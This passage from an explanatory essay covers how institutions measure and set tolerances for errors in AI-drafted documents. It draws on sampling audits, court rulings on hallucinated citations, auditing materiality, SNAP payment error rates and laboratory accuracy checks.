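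Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on one clinician reading chest X-rays. With the AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time but matched the experts in 15 of 38 cases, compared with 17 without it. A difference of two cases could easily be due to chance, and the researchers do not present it as proof of the model.

Institutions can also leave others to bear the harm from their errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models companies that use AI but bear only a fraction of the harm when it fails. In the model, each company checks less than would be best for society, and checking disappears altogether as that fraction approaches zero. The paper recommends strict liability and mandatory insurance, which would make companies pay for more of the harm. Its argument is theoretical, and it does not measure how much of the harm companies bear now.

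Within an office, a manager could try to correct the reviewer's incentives with random checks and penalties. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that checking less work costs less but gives workers more reason to cut corners. In the example, the penalties would have to make up for the 540 minutes of loss per error that the reviewer does not bear. If the manager fully checks 5% of memos, the penalty for each error found would have to be 540/0.05 minutes, or 180 hours of working time, which no reasonable employer would charge.

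Rewarding the checking itself may be more practical. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a bonus for visible checking makes more workers check and fewer delegate blindly. But an office can more easily see whether a reviewer opened a source than whether the reviewer read it.

### How a random sample reveals the error rate

Random checks are more useful for measurement. In a sampling audit, an office picks finished documents at random and has someone check each in full, starting from the sources. The share with an error is an estimate of the escape rate for all documents. If the office also samples drafts before review, it can estimate *q*, and the difference between the two rates shows how much review reduces the error rate.

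A sample with no errors also puts an upper limit on the error rate. If 1% of documents contain an error, the chance that 300 randomly chosen ones are all clean is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Someone who finds no errors in 300 can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. More generally, *n* clean documents support an upper limit of about 3/*n* at the same confidence level. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication. For a surgeon with 50 safe operations, the risk could still be as high as about 6%.

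Once an office produces a large number of documents, the exact number hardly affects how many it needs to check. To support a claim that its error rate is below 1%, it would have to check about 260 documents and find no errors if it produced 1,000, and about 300 if it produced 50,000 or five million. If a full check takes two hours, auditing 300 of 50,000 memos takes 600 hours, or less than a minute for each memo produced. Sampling saves small offices much less work. A department that sends out 200 memos a year would have to check 155 of them to support the same claim, so it might as well check them all.

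Most real audits will find some errors. If three documents in a sample of 300 are flawed, the estimated error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The audit also leaves nearly all the errors in place. If 1% of 50,000 memos are flawed, a sample of 300 will turn up about three of the 500 flawed memos, and the other 497 or so will still be in use.

Auditors also miss errors. If they notice only 60% of flawed documents, 300 clean results support an upper limit of about 1.7% on the error rate, instead of 1%. If they never look for omissions, the limit does not cover omissions. The usual margins of error do not account for missed errors, and *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems, warns that its own do not either. Using an AI auditor does not avoid the problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) says that people still have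 to label some cases to measure how often the AI auditor is wrong.

A sampling audit is easily confused with a spot check inside one document, which gets weaker as the document grows. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) consider a reviewer who checks five random claims in a text that contains two false ones. The reviewer misses both 22% of the time if the text has 10 claims and 88% of the time if it has 80. If half of all texts contain two false claims and the rest contain none, a 10-claim text that passes has an 82% chance of being sound, but an 80-claim text that passes has only a 53% chance. To keep the chance at 80% or more, the reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80.

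A director who checks five footnotes in a long report therefore learns little about whether the report is free of errors. The spot check does better when the number of errors grows in proportion to the length of the text. In Bańka and Chudziak's experiments, when a fifth of the claims in flawed texts were false at every length, an 80-claim text that passed still had a 76% chance of being sound.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

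Factories have long used acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks some items from a batch at random and accepts or rejects the whole batch according to how many are defective. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it a middle road between inspecting everything and inspecting nothing. Its main purpose is to decide whether to accept the batch, so the samples can be much smaller than those needed to estimate a defect rate.

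Suppose an office checks 50 memos from each large batch and releases the batch if no more than one is flawed. A batch with errors in 1% of its memos passes about 91% of the time. One with errors in 5% passes 28% of the time, and one with errors in 10% passes 3% of the time. If the office then checks every memo in the batches it rejects, it removes errors as well as measuring them. An office that cannot accept releasing more than a quarter of the batches with a 5% error rate needs a larger sample.

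Inspectors can also adjust their sampling to a supplier's record. Under the American military standard MIL-STD-105D, as Brown and Rutemiller describe it, inspectors who reject two out of five consecutive batches must allow fewer defects in later samples. They return to the normal limit after accepting five batches in a row, but must stop sampling if the stricter limit lasts for ten batches. After ten accepted batches with few defects, they may take much smaller samples. An office could apply the same rules to an AI drafter and go back to checking every document when sampling stops.

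The comparison with a factory works best if each batch comes from one process. If an office mixes routine letters with legal analysis in a batch, it could accept the batch because the letters are accurate, even if the legal analysis contains errors.

### Checking risky documents more often

A random sample may contain few of the documents that could do most harm. An office can check a larger share of those, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the overall error rate. Suppose 5,000 of its 50,000 memos are high-risk. It checks 200 of these and finds 10 flawed (5%), then checks 100 routine memos and finds one flawed (1%). In total, 11 of the 300 memos checked are flawed, or 3.7%. But high-risk memos are only a tenth of the output, so the estimate for all memos is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.4%.

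The correction can matter a lot. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports one test in which precision (the share of positive verdicts that were correct) was 67% in a sample of hard cases and 96% in a representative sample. The representative sample had only 24 cases, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Choosing what counts as risky is harder. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* warns that checking the answers about which the AI model is least confident can miss its confident errors. These could easily include a made-up reference with a full set of page numbers. The office should therefore keep some random checks in every group, including the one it considers safe.

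Breaking the results down by type also shows weaknesses that an average hides. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examines a system that extracts details such as housing and substance use from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An auditing program that used earlier results to choose each new case increasingly picked cases from the weak categories. This is an efficient way to show that a system falls short of a standard, but the raw error count from those cases would overstate the system's overall error rate.

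### Why a new model needs a new sample

An error rate measured from a sample applies only to the documents the sample was drawn from. Using last year's rate for next year's memos assumes that the model, the staff and the tasks stay much the same. *ASSERT* makes the general point that a larger sample narrows the margin of error for the cases an audit covered but does not extend the result to other cases.

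Model updates often make the assumption false. In the Princeton tests, the share of invented citations rose from 1.23% with GPT-4o to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If the share of drafts with an error rose by the same amount and reviewers still believed the old figure, then in Lijo's example they would spend less than two minutes on each draft, and about 4.5% of documents would go out with an error instead of 0.85%. The update would have made well-informed reviewers overconfident.

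Williams notes that models can also change under the same name, so an office may not know when its old sample no longer applies. The office could ask the supplier to keep the version fixed, or check a few documents every week and start a full audit when the results worsen. A new audit takes a lot of work if the aim is to stop checking altogether. Lijo calculates that, at the 0.85% threshold, an office would need 352 drafts in a row with no errors to justify stopping with 95% confidence, and another 352 for each new version.

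By the same calculation, review is sometimes unnecessary. The model that drafted the financial briefs made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which suggests an error rate below 2.1%, although this estimate is less certain because many of the briefs used the same accounts. If a full check took 27 minutes and an escaped error counted as 600 minutes, checking was worthwhile only when the error rate was above 4.5%. The office in the experiment could have skipped the review, but it would not have known that without first checking the 140 briefs.

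### Can statistics apply to documents that are all different?

Williams doubts that statistics can show whether an AI-written legal document is reliable, because each one is "not a sample from a space of writings". Williams considers statistics better suited to software that sorts evidence, partly because people can label a sample at a reasonable cost and the legal standard is itself a rate.

An institution can measure its error rate even though every document is different, just as hospitals measure complication rates across surgical patients who all differ. A firm could list the briefs it filed in a year, choose a sample at random and use a consistent test to decide whether each sampled brief contains an error.

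A more serious objection is that a full check can mean redoing the work, but an audit has to do this only for a sample of documents. If AI saves two hours on each of 50,000 memos and an auditor needs eight hours to redo the research for one, auditing 300 takes 2,400 hours out of the 100,000 saved. Experts may also disagree about whether a legal argument is sound, which is a reason to start with narrower questions, such as whether each cited case supports the sentence that cites it.

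A lawyer who signs a brief with an invented case can't defend it by showing that 99% of the firm's briefs have no errors, and a low average error rate is little assurance about an unusual brief on an obscure subject. The rate does help a firm decide whether to use the tool for a given task and how much review to require. Williams calls for published failure rates for each tool and task so that lawyers can make these decisions. Those rates, like a firm's own, would have to be estimated from a sample of generated documents.

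## What error rates do institutions accept?

An office that has measured its error rate still has to decide whether the rate is acceptable. It can use Lijo's model to decide if it can express the harm from every error as a number of minutes. Courts, auditors and public agencies set their tolerances in other ways. A court judges one decision at a time, an auditor adds up the amounts by which a company's accounts are wrong, and a benefits agency looks at a whole year of payments.

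### One false citation is too many

The Supreme Court of India accepts no fabricated material in a decision. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the insolvency case with six false citations, two justices ruled that a decision cannot stand "even if an iota of fake or hallucinated material" enters into it, whether the material affected the result directly, indirectly or hardly at all.

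The justices could have been more lenient, because the appellate tribunal had also relied on a genuine clause in the loan guarantee that may have been enough to decide the dispute. The justices quoted the clause but set aside both tribunals' rulings without giving an opinion on the merits.

Fake precedents have been compared to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, and called "invisible, insidious, and catastrophic by the time anyone notices". If one false precedent contaminates a whole decision, there is no point in measuring how much it affected the outcome.

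The limits of the rule are slightly unclear. It covers fake or hallucinated precedents, so it presumably doesn't cover a clerk's mistyped page number. But one of the six citations attached the wrong parties' names to a real judgment. It came with an invented paragraph, which revealed that a machine had made the mistake. Without that paragraph, a court would have had to guess whether the mistake was a machine's or a clerk's.

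### A right result with false support

Six months earlier, Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari of the Andhra Pradesh High Court had taken nearly the opposite view in the property dispute from Vijayawada (*Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*). He held that nonexistent citations do not invalidate an order if the trial judge stated the law correctly and applied it correctly to the facts. If the trial judge got either wrong by relying on AI, the order should be set aside.

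The trial judge had refused to throw out a court-appointed lawyer's report on the land, because a report is one piece of evidence to weigh at trial. Tilhari then ignored the four invented precedents and checked that reasoning against real law. He found that India's civil procedure code makes such a report evidence and lets the parties question its author. One genuine Supreme Court decision lets either side dispute the facts in such a report, and another holds that the report does not bind the court. The order was therefore sound, and the defendants could still challenge the report at trial.

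He listed the general harms of fake citations: they waste opponents' and courts' time, damage judges whose names appear on fictional opinions, and may deprive litigants of arguments based on real precedents.

In *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), the Supreme Court of India took up the same dispute and treated reliance on fake judgments as misconduct. Courts regularly ask whether an error was harmless, but that question makes less sense for misconduct.

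Deborah Leslie, the Georgia prosecutor who used AI in Hannah Payne's case, made an argument like Tilhari's. She claimed in her brief that withdrawing the false authorities did not affect "the correctness of the trial court's ruling", according to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026). She was more cautious in her sworn statement, quoted in Court TV's *Prosecutor apologizes for fictitious cases cited by AI in Supreme Court brief* (2026). There she wrote that the state's positions "did not depend solely on" the false authorities, which leaves open whether they depended on them in part.

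In *Payne v. State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated the lower court's order because it contained "numerous" false citations, and did not decide whether Payne was right. The opinion leaves open whether a single false citation would have been enough.

A California appeal court let an order that cited invented cases stand. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) describes the dispute, in which a man wanted visits with the dog his ex-wife had kept. The ex-wife's side cited a made-up precedent, *Marriage of Twigg*, which came from an article on Reddit. The man lost, and the court told his lawyer to write up its decision. Her draft cited *Twigg*, and the court signed it. She did not point out that the case was fake until after he had appealed. The appeal judges agreed that the trial court had erred, but held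 that the man had forfeited the complaint because his own lawyer had drafted the order and never objected.

Under an "iota" rule without that exception, a lawyer who noticed a fake case in a draft order could say nothing and then raise it on appeal.

### What each rule costs

The strict rule is easy to apply, because it only requires showing that a cited case does not exist. The lenient rule requires a judge to redo the reasoning, which was easy for Tilhari because the dispute was over a narrow point of law. Mixon (2026), a senior attorney at a California appeal court, argues in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* that a decision resting on invented cases is impossible to review and should therefore be reversed automatically. (The "tipsy coachman" is an old legal nickname for a judge who reaches the right result by the wrong route.) Tilhari's ruling shows that review is sometimes possible,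 but Mixon's argument is stronger where the result depended on the original judge's discretion, because nobody can be sure how that judge would have weighed the facts with the real law in mind.

The strict rule's main drawback is rehearings that don't change the result. Suppose 100 orders contain an invented citation and ten of them reach the wrong result. The strict rule sends all 100 back. Under the lenient rule, reviewing judges might spot eight of the ten wrong results and uphold the other 92 orders. The strict rule would then correct two more wrong results, if the rehearings go well, but would require 92 more rehearings. That is 46 rehearings for each extra correction, which is hard to justify in a dispute over visits to a dog but easier when a life sentence is at stake. Even then, the prisoner has to wait for the rehearing, as Payne is doing.

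The true share of wrong results is unknown but may be fairly low, because many of the invented cases in *Lacey* and *Johnson* were cited for correct statements of law. Neither rule affects an order if nobody looks up its citations, so a court that tolerates no errors can still miss a large share of them.

Courts can send a message about honesty without repeating the decision. The California judges upheld the order but fined the ex-wife's lawyer $5,000 and reported her to the state bar. For narrow legal questions, it seems better to punish whoever failed to check, and to repeat the decision only when a reviewer can't readily reach it from real law. An appeal court that follows this policy should also have the false citations removed from the order. The ex-wife's lawyer told the judges she had assumed someone had already vetted *Twigg*, because it was in the trial court's official record.

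### How auditors decide what is too small to matter

Auditors allow for some errors in a company's accounts. They set an amount, called materiality, above which errors could reasonably influence the people who use the accounts. PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010), a standard from the board that oversees the audits of US listed companies, requires auditors to set materiality as a specific figure. It also requires a lower figure, called tolerable misstatement, for each part of the accounts, because small errors can add up to a large one and auditors will miss some of them.

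British auditors use the same two levels and publish them. The auditor of Zotefoams, a foam manufacturer, set materiality for 2025 at 5% of pre-tax profit, or £1,023,000. It planned its detailed work around a lower limit of £716,000 and treated anything under £51,000 as trivial.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, shows how an auditor decides whether the errors in an account are within an acceptable limit. For example, an auditor might check every twentieth item in an account of 1,000 and find that those 50 items are overstated by $3,000 in total. Because the sample is a twentieth of the account, the auditor multiplies by 20 and estimates an overstatement of $60,000. If the limit, called the tolerable misstatement, is $50,000, the auditor can't accept the account as it stands. An estimate of $10,000 would be reassuring, but one of $45,000 probably would not, because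 the sample may by chance contain less error than the rest of the account.

The choice of limit involves a lot of judgment. The auditor of the telecoms company Vodafone (2026) raised materiality from €215 million to €270 million in a year, so an error of €250 million would no longer have been material. Nearly all of the increase came from using 2.5% instead of 2.0% of a profit measure that stayed at roughly €10.8 billion. The auditor chose the higher percentage partly because the company had finished a major reorganisation.

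Auditors of US companies have to set lower limits for errors in sensitive items, such as deals that involve a conflict of interest. The Journal of Accountancy explains that, under 1999 staff guidance from the SEC, the US securities regulator, companies should not rely on percentages alone to judge whether an error is material. It also quotes the guidance on cost: "Thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds."

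Most statements in a memo have no amount attached, but the idea behind materiality still applies. An error in the housing memo is material if it could change the committee's decision. The invented fall in fire injuries could change it, but a wrong volume number in a footnote would not.

Auditors also set tolerances for how often staff skip a required procedure, such as approving a payment. The PCAOB suggests that an auditor who relies heavily on a procedure might tolerate a failure rate of 5% or less, while one who has other evidence might accept 10% or more. By the same reasoning, a housing department that relies on human review alone to catch invented sources should tolerate fewer lapses in that review than one that also uses software to look up every citation.

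### Payment errors in food assistance

The US food assistance programme SNAP, formerly food stamps, tolerates a certain rate of payment errors, and exceeding it is expensive. States decide who qualifies and how much each household gets. Every month, state reviewers recheck a random sample of cases, and federal reviewers recheck some of those. The payment error rate is the sum of the overpayments and underpayments they find, divided by the benefits paid. Very small errors don't count (the cut-off was $57 in fiscal 2025).

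The error rate counts overpayments and underpayments together, without offsetting one against the other. If a state owes two households $200 each but pays one $260 and the other $140, it has paid the correct total of $400 but made $120 of errors, so its error rate on those two cases is 30%.

The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, according to the agriculture department, which oversees the programme (USDA, 2026). It was 10.93% the year before. USDA (2025) cautions that the rate does not measure fraud, and many of the errors are honest mistakes about income or household size.

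Congress has set the error-rate threshold at 6%. States at or above it have to submit a plan to fix the causes of their errors. Under a 2025 law, most of them will also have to pay part of the benefits from October 2027, which the federal government had always paid in full, according to News From The States. The table uses a count of states by Brookings, a think tank, and adds what a state that distributes $1 billion a year in benefits would pay.

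| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States, on 2025 rates | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 | $0 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 | $50 million |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 | $100 million |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | 13 | $150 million |
| Above about 13.3% | Delayed | 6, plus Washington, D.C. | $0 |

A state whose error rate slips from 5.99% to 6% owes $50 million. Oddly, the states with the most errors get extra time (last row). Alaska, whose rate is over 23%, has a one-year delay, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). A state at 13% could save $150 million in the first year by making slightly more errors. States are unlikely to do this on purpose, but a state in that position has less reason to reduce its errors quickly.

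A rate below 6% is achievable, since Idaho had 3.85% and South Dakota 2.47%, but it may still be hard for an average state. OPB reports a survey of state agencies in which the mistakes appeared to come equally from recipients and administrators. If the money splits the same way, the national rate would still be about 5.3% even if administrators made no mistakes. APHSA, which represents the state agencies, points out that the 2025 figures mostly predate the law. They therefore can't show whether the penalties work.

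The 6% tolerance applies to a state's overall error rate, not to individual households. If a reviewer finds that a family got too little, the state has to make up the difference, however low that rate is. A court that upholds an order with a fake citation, by contrast, is deciding whether to let one particular result stand.

### Stricter limits where errors can kill

Medical laboratories in the US have to pass regular accuracy checks under federal rules known as CLIA. An outside body sends each laboratory five samples and compares the laboratory's results with the right answers. For most kinds of test, a laboratory passes with four out of five. For blood groups it has to get all five right, because a transfusion of the wrong type can kill the patient.

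A pass mark of four out of five does not mean that regulators accept a 20% error rate in daily work. A laboratory that is right 95% of the time would pass about 98% of these rounds, while one that is right 80% of the time would fail about a quarter of them. Five samples are far too few to show that errors are rare. The difference between the two limits is useful for document review. For example, a hospital could accept some clumsy wording in AI-drafted notes but reject any drafting tool that names the wrong drug in a test.

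### When the same error repeats

Human errors tend to vary. One clerk misreads a date, another adds a zero, and some of the damage cancels out. But an AI system that misapplies a rule may make the same mistake in every file it processes.

Suppose 10,000 invoices are each wrong by $60. If the errors go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about $6,000. If they all go in the same direction, the total is off by $600,000. An auditor with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000 would accept the first set of accounts and reject the second. SNAP's method would count $600,000 of errors in both. The auditor's method is better at exposing a repeated error, but it can miss thousands of people harmed by random errors that cancel in the total. An agency that sends AI-drafted decisions to the public would need both measures.

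If an institution sets its tolerance by counting flawed documents, a hundred letters with unrelated errors count the same as a hundred letters with the same wrong sentence. The repeated error is easier to fix, because one correction to the instructions stops it and a search finds the letters already sent, but it can also spread much faster if nobody notices.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, the subject of the *Amato* case that Deloitte's report misquoted, grew in this way without any AI. It estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and used the estimates to raise unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people. An office should therefore record the cause of each error and the number of documents affected, and respond to a repeating cause before the total reaches its limit.

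### Why an invented source is worse than a slip

Auditors treat fraud differently from error, even when the amounts are the same. Under PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor who discovers fraud must ordinarily think more broadly about what else may be wrong. A source invented by a language model is not fraud, because the model has no intent to deceive, but it is similarly a reason to question the other evidence in the document.

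Suppose one drafter in ten never opens the sources, and all drafters mistype a page number in a fifth of their documents. If a manager finds a wrong page number, the chance that its drafter skipped the sources is still one in ten. If only drafters who skip the sources let invented works through, a single invented work proves that its drafter skipped them, and everything else that person has drafted needs checking. Real cases are less clear-cut. For example, the wider check in *Johnson v. Dunn* found no more invented works.

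An institution can therefore reasonably tolerate some slips but set a limit of zero for inventions, so that each one it finds leads to a wider check. This is less drastic than India's rule, because the institution may still accept the document.

### Who bears the errors

An AI system's average error rate can be within an institution's tolerance even when a small group gets most of the errors. If the system makes mistakes in 10.5% of letters to one person in twenty and 0.5% of letters to everyone else, its overall error rate is 1%, but the small group receives more than half of the wrong letters. These might be people with unusual work histories or documents in another language. Human staff may also serve such groups badly, but an agency that moves every case to one system exposes them all to the same weakness at once.

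The size of an error is also a poor guide to its harm. SNAP counts a $60 underpayment the same way as a $60 overpayment, although a family without savings may go hungry after an underpayment and have to repay an overpayment. Auditors set lower limits for sensitive accounts, and laboratories apply a stricter rule to blood groups. Institutions could similarly set separate limits for the groups and statements where an error does the most damage.

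### Does AI have to be perfect, or only better than people?

If human staff make a serious mistake in 5% of benefit letters and an AI-assisted process does so in 2%, switching would cut the number of wrong letters in a batch of 50,000 from 2,500 to 1,000. An agency that refused to switch because AI errors are more embarrassing would find it hard to justify the extra 1,500 wrong letters to the people who received them. The strongest argument for accepting AI errors is that the alternative is human errors, which institutions have accepted for so long that they hardly notice doing so.

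Comparing AI's error rate with people's requires a human error rate, which few institutions have. SNAP is unusual because reviewers have measured its errors for decades, so a state that brought in AI could see whether its error rate fell. Legal drafting has no such baseline, since the Princeton tests of ChatGPT did not include lawyers. The comparison also has to cover both drafting and review. Comparing raw AI drafts with human documents that colleagues have already corrected makes AI look worse than it is, while assuming that reviewers catch AI errors as easily as human ones makes it look better.

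A lower error rate may not mean less harm. In the example, the switch does more harm than good if the average AI error is more than two and a half times as damaging as the average human one. Higher volume can also cancel out the gain, since 150,000 letters at a 2% error rate would include 3,000 wrong ones. The higher volume may still be worthwhile if some of the extra letters help people who would otherwise have waited for months, but the agency can't say it has reduced the number of errors.

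Another objection applies whatever the error rate. Some of the 1,000 people who get a wrong letter from the AI-assisted process would have got the right answer from the clerks, even though the clerks would have failed 2,500 people. They can fairly ask for a reason. A clerk who made a mistake can usually explain what went wrong, but a signatory who never read the file can't.

That objection matters less where errors are quick and easy to correct. If a system that makes fewer mistakes overall underpays a family, the family loses little as long as they can phone the agency, reach someone who will open the file and get the missing money within days. But if a court relies on invented cases to deny a prisoner's request for a new trial, the prisoner may lose months or years, and a low average error rate is not a good reason to let the order stand unexamined.
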